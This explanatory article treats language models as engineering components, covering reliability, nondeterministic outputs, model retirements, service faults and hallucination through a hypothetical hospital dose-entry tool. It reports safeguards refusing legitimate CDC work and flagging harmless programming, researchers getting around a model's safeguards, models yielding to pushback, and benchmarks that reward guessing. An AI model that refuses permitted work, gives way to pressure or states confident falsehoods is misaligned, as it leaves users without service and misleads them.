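# Reliability of large language models as engineering components: what providers will not guarantee, and what that means in safety-relevant systems

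## What kind of engineering component is a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Most people know these models as chatbots, but companies also build them into larger systems, where they may extract facts from medical records or draft maintenance orders for trains. Often nobody reads the output before another program acts on it. A model used this way is an engineering component, and the designers of the rest of the system have to ask how often it fails and what happens when it does, as they would for a pump. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, judged on evidence from before December 2025 that existing techniques lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

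Such a system usually has a provider and an integrator. The provider is the company that trains or serves the model. The integrator is the customer that builds the model into a larger system and is responsible for that system.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital writes 200,000 discharge notes a year and, as the integrator, uses a tool that runs on a language model to process them. The tool reads each note and enters the medication doses into the hospital's ordering system. A dangerous failure is one that can lead to harm, which here means a wrong dose that reaches a patient. The tool also fails when it can't process a note and passes it to a pharmacist, but that takes only a few minutes of the pharmacist's time.

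### From text to probabilities

Bengio and colleagues explain that language models learn a task from data instead of hand-written instructions. Whenever the output is wrong during training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between simple processing units.

To produce an answer, the software cuts the incoming text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and runs them through the network. The result is a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities,

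$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. $T$ is the temperature, which sets how random the draw is. In AWS's *Request and Response*, documentation for Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's cloud, it runs from 0 to 1, with 1 as the default. Another setting there cuts off the least likely tokens before the draw.

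Suppose a note reads "metoprolol 25 mg bd", where "bd" is prescriber's shorthand for twice a day. At $T = 1$, the next token in the tool's output is "twice" with a probability of 92% and "once" with 8%, so the patient's daily dose is halved in eight runs out of a hundred. At $T = 0.5$ the share of wrong runs falls to about 0.75%, and it approaches zero as $T$ does. But with a more obscure abbreviation, the wrong token might be the more likely one, and lowering $T$ to zero would then make the tool wrong every time. The probabilities reflect which text tends to follow which, not how likely the dose is to be right.

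Customers of recent models cannot always adjust this setting anyway. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs them to leave temperature out of their requests altogether, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 that includes it can return an error. Many newer models also generate intermediate steps before the final answer. Anthropic calls this thinking, and on Fable 5.2 customers cannot switch it off. Each token of the intermediate text comes from the same kind of draw, so an early divergence can carry through to the dose. (Small arithmetic differences on the provider's machines can change an output even without a random draw.)

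### How a customer reaches a model

Many integrators send requests over the internet to an interface that the model's developer runs. Others go through a cloud platform that they already use. Claude Fable 5.2 is available directly from Anthropic and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google's cloud has two versions of the service, one that Anthropic operates and one that Google operates, so the company that serves a model may not be the company that trained it.

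The platform used to access a model can change how the component behaves. An older Anthropic tool for operating a computer still works with Fable 5.2 on Amazon's Bedrock service, but Anthropic says that requests including it return an error on every other platform. An integrator who records only the model's name therefore has an incomplete record of what the system contains.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the integrator can instead download them and run the model on its own hardware. The integrator then decides when anything changes, but it also has to serve and monitor the model. The developer cannot recall a defective version, which Bengio and colleagues list among the particular difficulties of open-weight models.

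### Reliable, accurate, safe

Engineers define reliability as a probability. In Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), it is the probability that an item performs as required over a stated interval, under given conditions. For something that works case by case, a number of uses can take the place of the interval. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define the reliability of a language model this way, as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure. If each use fails independently with probability $p$, the reliability over $n$ uses is

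$$R(n) = (1-p)^n.$$

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a fixed set of tests. Suppose the dose-entry tool gets 999 of 1,000 test notes right, an accuracy of 99.9%, and has the same error rate in the hospital. About 548 notes arrive each day, so the chance of a day without a wrong entry is $0.999^{548}$, or 58%. The chance of a week without one is about 2%, which makes the tool unreliable for a hospital that needs error-free weeks, despite its accuracy.

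The formula assumes that errors are independent, and they may not be. Two tools with 99.9% accuracy would each make about 200 wrong entries a year. One might scatter them across all wards, while the other might make all of them on notes from a single clinic with an odd way of writing insulin doses. In the second case, the hospital could send that clinic's notes to a pharmacist. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software. An average success rate does not distinguish predictable failures on particular tasks from random failures at the same rate, or a formatting mistake from a deleted file.

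Their use of the word reliability differs somewhat from the engineering definition. They score consistency on a task as $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always fails scores 1, the maximum. Consistency is useful to measure because a steady failure is easier to plan around. But an agent that always fails has no reliability under the IEC definition, which is the one that matters for a hospital's weekly count of wrong doses.

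ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. What counts as tolerable depends on society's current values. The risk that remains after all safeguards are in place is called residual risk.

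Nothing in that chain depends on whether a component meets its specification, so a reliable component can still be part of an unsafe system. Suppose the dose-entry tool copies every number from every note correctly, as its specification requires. Levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, is dosed in micrograms, but the dose field in the ordering system takes milligrams. A note for 100 micrograms therefore becomes an order for 100 milligrams, a thousand times too much. Conversely, a tool that hands every second note to a pharmacist is unreliable but does no harm.

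Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software and safety for nearly 40 years, argues in a column in Communications of the ACM that safety for this reason belongs to whole systems and never to software alone. The same reliable gun is harmless in a deserted area and lethal in a crowded mall. Leveson also rejects probabilistic safety estimates as a guide to reality, because virtually every accident in hundreds of reports involved a system whose risk assessment had ruled that accident out. This part of the argument is weaker, because accident reports leave out the assessments that turned out to be right. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues take the milder position that reliability and safety call for the same statistical reasoning when every failure of a system is catastrophic. For the hospital, that suggests counting the wrong doses that reach patients as well as the tool's wrong outputs.

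Safety engineers also sort failures by their effect. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* gives the example of a shutdown valve. Failing to close on demand is a dangerous failure, while closing for no reason is a safe one because the plant only loses production. The paper also separates failures that an alarm reveals at once from those that stay hidden until someone needs the component. An empty dose field in a language model's output is easy to notice, but a plausible wrong dose looks just like a right one, which puts it in the worst category, dangerous and undetected.

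### Why software does not wear out

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, divides failures by cause into random hardware failures and systematic failures (definitions reproduced in Ladkin, 2018, *Systematic and random error in systems*). A random hardware failure results from physical degradation. Nobody can predict when a given valve will stick, but a large population of valves sticks at a predictable rate. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a mistake in the specification, the design or the code. Repairing the part or replacing it with an identical one usually does not help, because only a change to the design or to the way people make or use the part removes the cause.

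Software has no parts that corrode or fatigue, so under the standard all of its failures are systematic. If a conventional program fails on an input today, it will fail on that input tomorrow. Some engineers conclude that statistics has no place in judging software, and a note in the standard lends them support: the events that lead to systematic failures are hard to predict, so nobody can accurately quantify the rate. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* rejects the conclusion. The program's response may be fixed, but the inputs arrive at random, and so the failures do too. In symbols, the probability that the next use fails is

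$$p = \sum_x q(x)\, f(x),$$

where $q(x)$ is the share of actual use that consists of input $x$ and $f(x)$ is the chance that the software fails on it. The note's worry does not go away entirely, because someone still has to find out $q$, and before deployment that is partly guesswork.

For a conventional program, $f(x)$ is normally either 0 or 1. For a language model that draws its tokens at random it can be anything in between, like the 8% in the metoprolol example, and this makes the classification awkward. By the rule in IEC 61508, whatever is not a random hardware failure is systematic, and a model's errors therefore qualify. By the definition in Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015), a systematic failure "consistently occurs" under particular conditions, which an 8% error does not. (Different committees, with almost no members in common, wrote the two definitions, as Ladkin points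 out.)

The IEC 61508 reading is more useful for an integrator. Training has built the 8% failure rate into the weights, so it will persist, and a new server will not remove it. The triggering condition raises the chance of failure each time it occurs, rather than causing a failure every time as it did in older software. Every copy of the model shares the weakness, so a hundred hospitals that run it with the same instructions will all have trouble with the same abbreviation, whereas a hundred valves do not normally wear out on the same day.

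### A sensor, a library and a model

A pressure sensor comes with a datasheet, which might specify readings within 0.5% of the true pressure at any temperature between −20 and 80 °C. In Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a pump must deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute, and a shutdown valve must close within 15 seconds. A deviation is an accepted error if it stays within the limits and a failure if it exceeds them. Users often see higher failure rates than those on datasheets, because manufacturers' figures mainly cover random hardware failures in the middle of a component's life, while users also encounter worn-out and badly calibrated parts.

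A conventional software library, such as one that converts units, needs no tolerance band because its specification fixes the right output for each permitted input. Any departure is a bug that a programmer can reproduce and correct. The guarantee does not extend beyond the specification. Leveson's column in Communications of the ACM cites the inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe in that launcher but led to the loss of the Ariane 5 that reused it.

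A language model has neither a tolerance nor a complete specification of correct output. Tolerances work for quantities like pressure because a small deviation usually has small consequences, but in text one extra character can turn "5 mg" into "50 mg". The hospital can specify some of what it wants, such as the format of an entry or the list of permitted drugs. But the correct dose is the one the prescriber meant, and the hospital needs the model because nobody has a rule that computes this from free text.

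| | Pressure sensor | Software library | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defines correct output | True pressure, within a tolerance | A specification for each permitted input | Partial rules, and human judgement for the rest |
| Typical cause of failure | Wear, poor calibration | A mistake in code or requirements | Tendencies from training |
| Same input again | Same reading, within tolerance | Normally the same output | Possibly a different output |
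| Usual remedy | Recalibrate or replace | Correct the code | Change the instructions, the model or the system around it |

Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5.2 specifies the interface exactly but describes the model's behaviour through observations. The interface accepts up to a million tokens of context by default, allows up to 128,000 tokens of output per request, and returns named errors for requests that break the rules. According to the documentation, the previous model "usually follows" an instruction to answer without deliberating, but in Anthropic's tests the same instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above. Anthropic therefore advises customers who switch models to repeat their comparison of effort levels on their own tests.

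## Why can the same request produce different results?

A model can give different outputs for the same request even when its weights are unchanged, which is called nondeterminism. Outputs can also differ because someone has replaced the model or altered the service around it between requests. A hospital that gets two different doses from the same discharge note needs to know which has happened. It can measure steady random variation and plan for it, but a change to the model or service may have made its earlier measurements invalid.

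### Random draws and rounding

Some of the variation is deliberate, like the random draw that halves the metoprolol dose in some runs. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), so in theory the output should be the same every time. In practice it often isn't, even for customers who can still set the temperature to zero.

The variation that remains under greedy decoding comes from rounding. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. BF16, a 16-bit format that is common in language models, has room for 1 and for 1.0078125 but for nothing in between, so the chip rounds any result in that gap to the nearer end. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers come first, the result is

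$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043 \rightarrow 1.0078125.$$

If the 1 comes earlier, there are two roundings, both downwards:

$$(0.0016 + 1) \rightarrow 1, \qquad 1 + 0.0027 \rightarrow 1.$$

The middle of the gap is about 1.0039. Adding both small numbers to 1 gives a sum above this midpoint, but adding only one of them does not. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, adding these three numbers in either order gives the same result.

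A language model adds up thousands of products for many of the numbers it computes, and the chip spreads this work over many cores. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab article by Horace He and colleagues, rejects most of the popular explanation that nondeterminism arises because the cores finish in an unpredictable order. The team repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor (GPU), and the results agreed to the last bit.

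To use its chips efficiently, a server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with how busy the server is. A large batch contains enough sums for each core to do whole ones by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. That changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. The hospital may send an identical note at 3 a.m. and at 10 a.m., but it probably shares the server with fewer requests at 3 a.m. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that what the other customers wrote makes no difference.

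### One token, then all the others

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the most likely token is usually much more probable than any other. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model's next word was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In another run of the same question, the next word was "have", by 46.65% to 46.64%. Because each token depends on the text before it, the two runs then generated the rest of their answers from different text.

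Gond and colleagues measured how quickly outputs diverge after such a flip. They sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, one at a time, and then repeated them at six per second so that the server had to batch them. Each output was 512 tokens long. The two versions of an output typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

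Thinking Machines Lab's experiment used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, and a single prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The team ran it 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference was harmless. A ten-token dose entry has far fewer places to diverge than a page about Feynman, unless the model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before giving the dose.

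Yuan and colleagues examined whether the flips affect correctness in a study presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on five benchmarks in mathematics and programming. Two were reasoning models, which generate long intermediate steps. In the tests with greedy decoding, the team used two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They compared the 12 resulting configurations in BF16, in FP32 and in a second 16-bit format.

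The largest effect was on AIME'24, a set of competition problems. In BF16, the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32 both figures were zero. The 9.15 points sound worse than they are, because AIME'24 has only 30 problems and a single one moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points, or about five problems, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere. (In FP32, 2.2% did.)

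The wording changed far more often than the score. The hospital should still be careful with averages like these, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. If ten notes go from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, the tool's accuracy is unchanged, but ten patients have new errors in their orders.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is batch-invariant computation. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a chip, normally add numbers in whatever order suits the current batch. A batch-invariant kernel adds each request's numbers in the same order, however many other requests are in the batch. The team had to rewrite three operations: matrix multiplication, a step that rescales numbers, and attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

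Deterministic serving is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the default settings of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The deterministic version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after the team improved its attention kernel. Gond and colleagues found a larger slowdown in SGLang, a similar program. A server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens a second, but only 415 when one of the requests required a deterministic answer, because the whole batch then had to use the slower kernels. They suggest that this may be why deterministic serving is largely confined to debugging and verification.

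One system generates text quickly without fixing the order of additions, then recalculates it in fixed-size blocks that do keep the order fixed. If a token does not match, the system goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed this correction. *MarginGate* (2026) saves further work by rechecking only tokens for which another candidate had a similar score. Such methods are still needed because batch-invariant matrix multiplication can be slow. In tests for *CoRun* (2026), it was up to 36.2 times slower than the standard kernels.

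Higher-precision arithmetic is another option. Yuan and colleagues report that running entirely in FP32 takes twice the memory and twice the time of BF16, so they developed a hybrid that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. Fewer than 3.4% of its answers diverged. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes an intervention with less overhead, which adds less than 4% to the response time on one type of GPU when batches are small. It makes outputs at different precisions agree more often but does not guarantee identical outputs.

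vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as still in beta. Operators can turn it on with one setting on suitable NVIDIA, AMD or Intel chips. The developers have validated it for open-weight models including DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and warn that it may slow the server down. It also works at temperatures above zero. If the operator fixes the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws, the same draws recur and produce the same text.

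Only the server's operator can use that setting. A hospital that uses a model through a provider's interface depends on the provider to offer an equivalent. If the hospital ran the model itself, it would also have to keep the hardware and software versions constant, because a new GPU or a library update can change the results.

### Repeating the same wrong dose

A deterministic model can still be wrong, and it will repeat the same error every time. Suppose 400 notes a year contain an abbreviation, and the model assigns a 60% probability to the wrong reading. The tool enters about 240 wrong doses if it samples at a temperature of 1, but 400 if it uses greedy decoding with perfectly repeatable arithmetic. If the probability of the wrong reading were 40%, the same change would reduce the errors from about 160 to none.

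Determinism also ensures the same result only for identical requests, and hardly any of the hospital's 200,000 notes are identical. If two doctors describe the same prescription in slightly different words, a deterministic tool can get one note right and the other wrong every time.

Deterministic output would help the hospital mainly when it investigates an error. A pharmacist who finds a wrong dose could run the same note again, reproduce the mistake, and test whether a new instruction fixes it. If the output varied randomly, one correct rerun would be weak evidence that the instruction worked. But the hospital couldn't use a second run to check the first, because a deterministic tool would repeat any error.

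### What a named snapshot fixes

The model itself may also change. Providers release new versions every few months, and an undated model name may be an alias for whichever version the provider chooses. An integrator can keep the weights constant and avoid an unnoticed switch by requesting a snapshot, a fixed version with a date in its name, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after its August 2025 snapshot shut down, and which model it would then point to. The thread gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 GPT-5 snapshot.

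A snapshot does not last long by the standards of hospital equipment. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to the model fail after the retirement date. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic told developers that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027, less than 15 months after the date in the snapshot's name. At that pace, a tool the hospital wants to keep for ten years would need about eight model changes, each with its own round of tests.

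Notice of a model's retirement may not reach everyone either. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own interface, but it advises those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Amazon sets its own retirement schedule for Bedrock, and Google does the same for the version of the service it operates.

Much of what determines an answer is not part of the model snapshot. The provider still chooses which chips run the model, how to route requests to them, and which filters to apply to inputs and outputs, and the contract may let it change any of these.

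### Faults in the service

In 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since launch. In a comment reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model was a static file on tens of thousands of identical servers. He said the company saw nowhere for drift to occur, but events in 2025 showed where it could.

A bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025, and its effect grew in the last week, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). It was one of three overlapping faults that Anthropic later described, summarised in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). This bug was a routing error related to the length of text a server could handle, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.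 The second fault, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, corrupted token generation in three models. The third was in a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip. It disrupted the step that picks out the most likely tokens and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

None of these bugs were in the model weights, so requesting a dated snapshot did not protect customers from them. Anthropic serves its models on three families of chips, and each bug's symptoms and frequency varied by platform, which made the complaints hard to interpret.

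The company also said that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load. This is compatible with the effect of batch size, because load can change which of two nearly tied tokens a model selects without necessarily making its answers worse on average.

Software closer to the user can cause similar problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such problems with its programming tool in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking, a bug then kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and later an instruction to be brief reduced the score on one evaluation by 3%. The changes also affected customers who had built on Anthropic's kit for making agents, but not those who sent requests directly to the API. Reviews and automated tests missed the bug, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish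 the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

The hospital would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose its tool averages one error per 1,000 test notes, and a fault at the provider triples the rate. The next test of 1,000 notes would show about three errors. But an unchanged tool would make three or more errors in about 8% of such tests, so the result would be weak evidence of a fault.

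Outages are much easier to detect. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026) reports that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for very long texts returned unusually many errors for a little over an hour on 10 January 2026. Even if every request had failed, the hospital would have had about 26 notes waiting for a pharmacist. A month of slightly worse answers is more dangerous, because the tool would have entered the doses as usual.

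### Safeguards that refuse legitimate work

Providers also run safeguards that block requests for dangerous help, and these sometimes block ordinary professional work. In 2025, Anthropic's general commercial model refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the episode, which came up in a lawsuit over the federal government's later ban on Anthropic's products. The court saw nothing in the record to indicate that the CDC blamed malice or negligence, or was unhappy with the solution.

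The court attributed the refusals to the CDC's use of the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, a version tailored to government users. On the commercial version, safeguards can intervene as soon as they detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful. Claude Gov has a monitor that records risk scores but cannot block anything. If two Claude customers ask the same question, one may therefore get an answer and the other a refusal.

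Discharge notes mention overdoses, poisonings and dangerous infections, so the hospital could run into similar blocks. A refusal is a safe failure as long as the tool detects it and sends the note to a pharmacist. A safeguard that the customer cannot see is harder to handle. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model had hidden safeguards aimed at certain work on developing language models. Anthropic soon apologised and made them visible, but it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while it refined them.

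### Withdrawal by government order

Three days after that release, customers lost all access to the model. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationalities in real time.

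The directive was a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of the models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department often sends such letters to companies that export chips to China, but had never sent one this broad.

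The government was reacting to a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same ones. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 back to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

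A hospital that had built its tool on Fable 5 would have had no model for about 10,400 notes over those 19 days, and would not have had the 60 days to prepare. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a hospital that had already tested its tool with one of them could have switched.

Anthropic also changed the service around Fable 5 when it redeployed the model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it announced a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless programming work more often. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notification and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. An integrator that had tested only Fable 5 would then have some of its requests answered by a model it had never tested.

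## Why do good test results not guarantee good behaviour on new inputs?

Suppose the provider changes nothing for a year, and the hospital's tool has handled 999 of 1,000 test notes correctly. Nearly every note it reads after that will be new. The score predicts the tool's accuracy on new notes only if they resemble the test notes in the ways that affect the model's output. Engineers can often assume this kind of resemblance when they test a physical component. A pressure sensor accurate at 20 °C and 40 °C will almost certainly be accurate at 30 °C, because the properties of its materials change gradually with temperature.

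A right answer on one note is weak evidence about another that looks like it, because sentences can't be placed on a scale the way 30 can be placed between 20 and 40. "Methotrexate 10 mg weekly" and "methotrexate 10 mg daily" differ by one word, but the first is an ordinary arthritis prescription and the second can kill. "One tablet once a day" and "1 tab od" look quite different but mean the same thing. A unit converter's specification gives the right output for values that weren't tested, but the hospital has no rule that gives the dose a prescriber meant.

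### Small changes in wording

Wording can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested this on three small models, using the same set of questions and 12 messages that push back against a model's answer. Two writers each wrote six of the messages before seeing any responses. For one model, Qwen 3.5 4B, 36 questions qualified. Compared with a standard script, one message made the model give way on eight fewer of these questions, and another on three more. If a team had tested only the standard script, its results would have depended on the script's wording as well as on the model.

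The effect can be much larger. *AfriSyCo* (2026) reports an experiment with questions in Twi, a Ghanaian language, in which a small model chose the answer that the prompt endorsed in 34 of 48 cases. After the prompt was paraphrased, the model did so in two.

Repeating a test with the same input doesn't necessarily show how a model will respond to a slightly different one. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models received identical gene data and two similar requests for a ranked list of 20 genes. Each request produced nearly the same list every time it was repeated, but for some models the two requests produced lists with very little in common. A hospital that ran each test note ten times and got the same dose each time could wrongly conclude that the model would be as reliable on a slightly different note.

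Stronger models' scores depend less on how the prompt is worded, at least on average. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three sets of instructions: a bare question, a detailed method to follow, and a demand for a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4's scores varied by no more than 0.2 points. For Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model, scores on the best and worst prompts were 45 points apart, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review of such studies.

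Ku's result suggests that frontier models can tolerate some rephrasing. But the multiple-choice questions list five permitted answers, which specifies the task more fully than a discharge note does. A stable average can also hide changes in which questions the model gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues' measure of robustness to rephrasing has the same limitation, because it divides accuracy on paraphrased tasks by accuracy on the originals.

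A medical example suggests how a model might fail when a prompt is reworded. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. The original prompt produced the right diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. With different vocabulary, the diagnosis was still right, but the output no longer used the field names that the prompt required. With the sentences rearranged, the diagnosis changed to fluid in the lungs. A program that reads the output would catch the wrong field names but not the wrong diagnosis. The study used old models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so it is poor evidence about current failure rates.

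### Facts that appear only once

Models also produce plausible falsehoods with no sign of doubt, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, none of them in the right season.

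Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Suppose that this text contains no errors at all. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible falsehoods, and imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text and half are random falsehoods from $E$. The model can serve as a judge in this test: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$. If it misjudges a share $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ of the items ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the share of falsehoods in its own output satisfies

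$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The proof treats two kinds of misjudgement separately. A falsehood that the model accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$ in the output but a weight of only $1/(2|E|)$ in the test, so it counts at least twice as much in the output. The model can also reject a valid statement because its probability does not exceed the $1/|E|$ threshold. If the model is calibrated, its output has as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. Valid statements can hold at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, and falsehoods must hold the rest. The term $\delta$ measures how far the model departs from calibration. Pretraining tends to keep it small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would fit the text better.

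So a calibrated model will produce falsehoods wherever it can't distinguish them from truths. Spelling has patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays have none, and each person has 364 wrong ones. To estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training text, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of the birthdays in a sample appear exactly once, then roughly a fifth of further birthday mentions will concern people who are not in the sample yet. With $N$ training examples and a share $s$ of facts seen once, the error rate on birthdays is, with at least 99% probability,

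$$\mathrm{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

With $s = 20\%$ and $\delta = 0$, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion. People often quote the result as "20% seen once means at least 20% hallucinated", which holds only approximately, and only for a lot of data.

Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found in controlled simulations that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once, as predicted. Miao and Kearns also deliberately made a model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training data. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, as expected from the $\delta$ term.

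The birthday theorem assumes that the facts are random, independent of one another and expressible in only one way. It also covers only models fresh from pretraining. Later training can break calibration, and Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is not inevitable in general: a database of answers that otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. Breaking calibration may not be enough, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, analysed an earlier version of the theory and traced hallucination to a simpler property, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. More data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model with this property, calibrated or not. (In that framework a statement counts as a fact only if it belongs to the source of the training text, so even a true statement counts as a hallucination if the source lacks it.)

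The theorem does not explain why fake references are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors publicise their work, so most publications appear many times in the training text, and the theorem gives no reason to expect many errors about them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this and plausibly suggests a different explanation, that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

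The hospital's tool mostly copies doses that are in the note, but the birthday example applies when the note leaves one out. If a doctor writes "continue usual lamotrigine", an epilepsy drug, that patient's dose never appeared in any training text. A common dose would look right in the ordering system but might be wrong for the patient. Retrieving the patient's record could supply the missing number, but *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) points out that models can misinterpret what they retrieve or fail to resolve a conflict between two sources.

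### Tests that reward a guess

Later training could teach a model to leave the lamotrigine field empty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining to answer. Developers choose training methods and models partly by such scores.

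A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a model that is right with probability $p$ gains by answering only when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If the hospital considers a wrong dose 999 times as bad as a correct dose is good, the tool should enter a dose only when that dose is more than 99.9% likely to be right.

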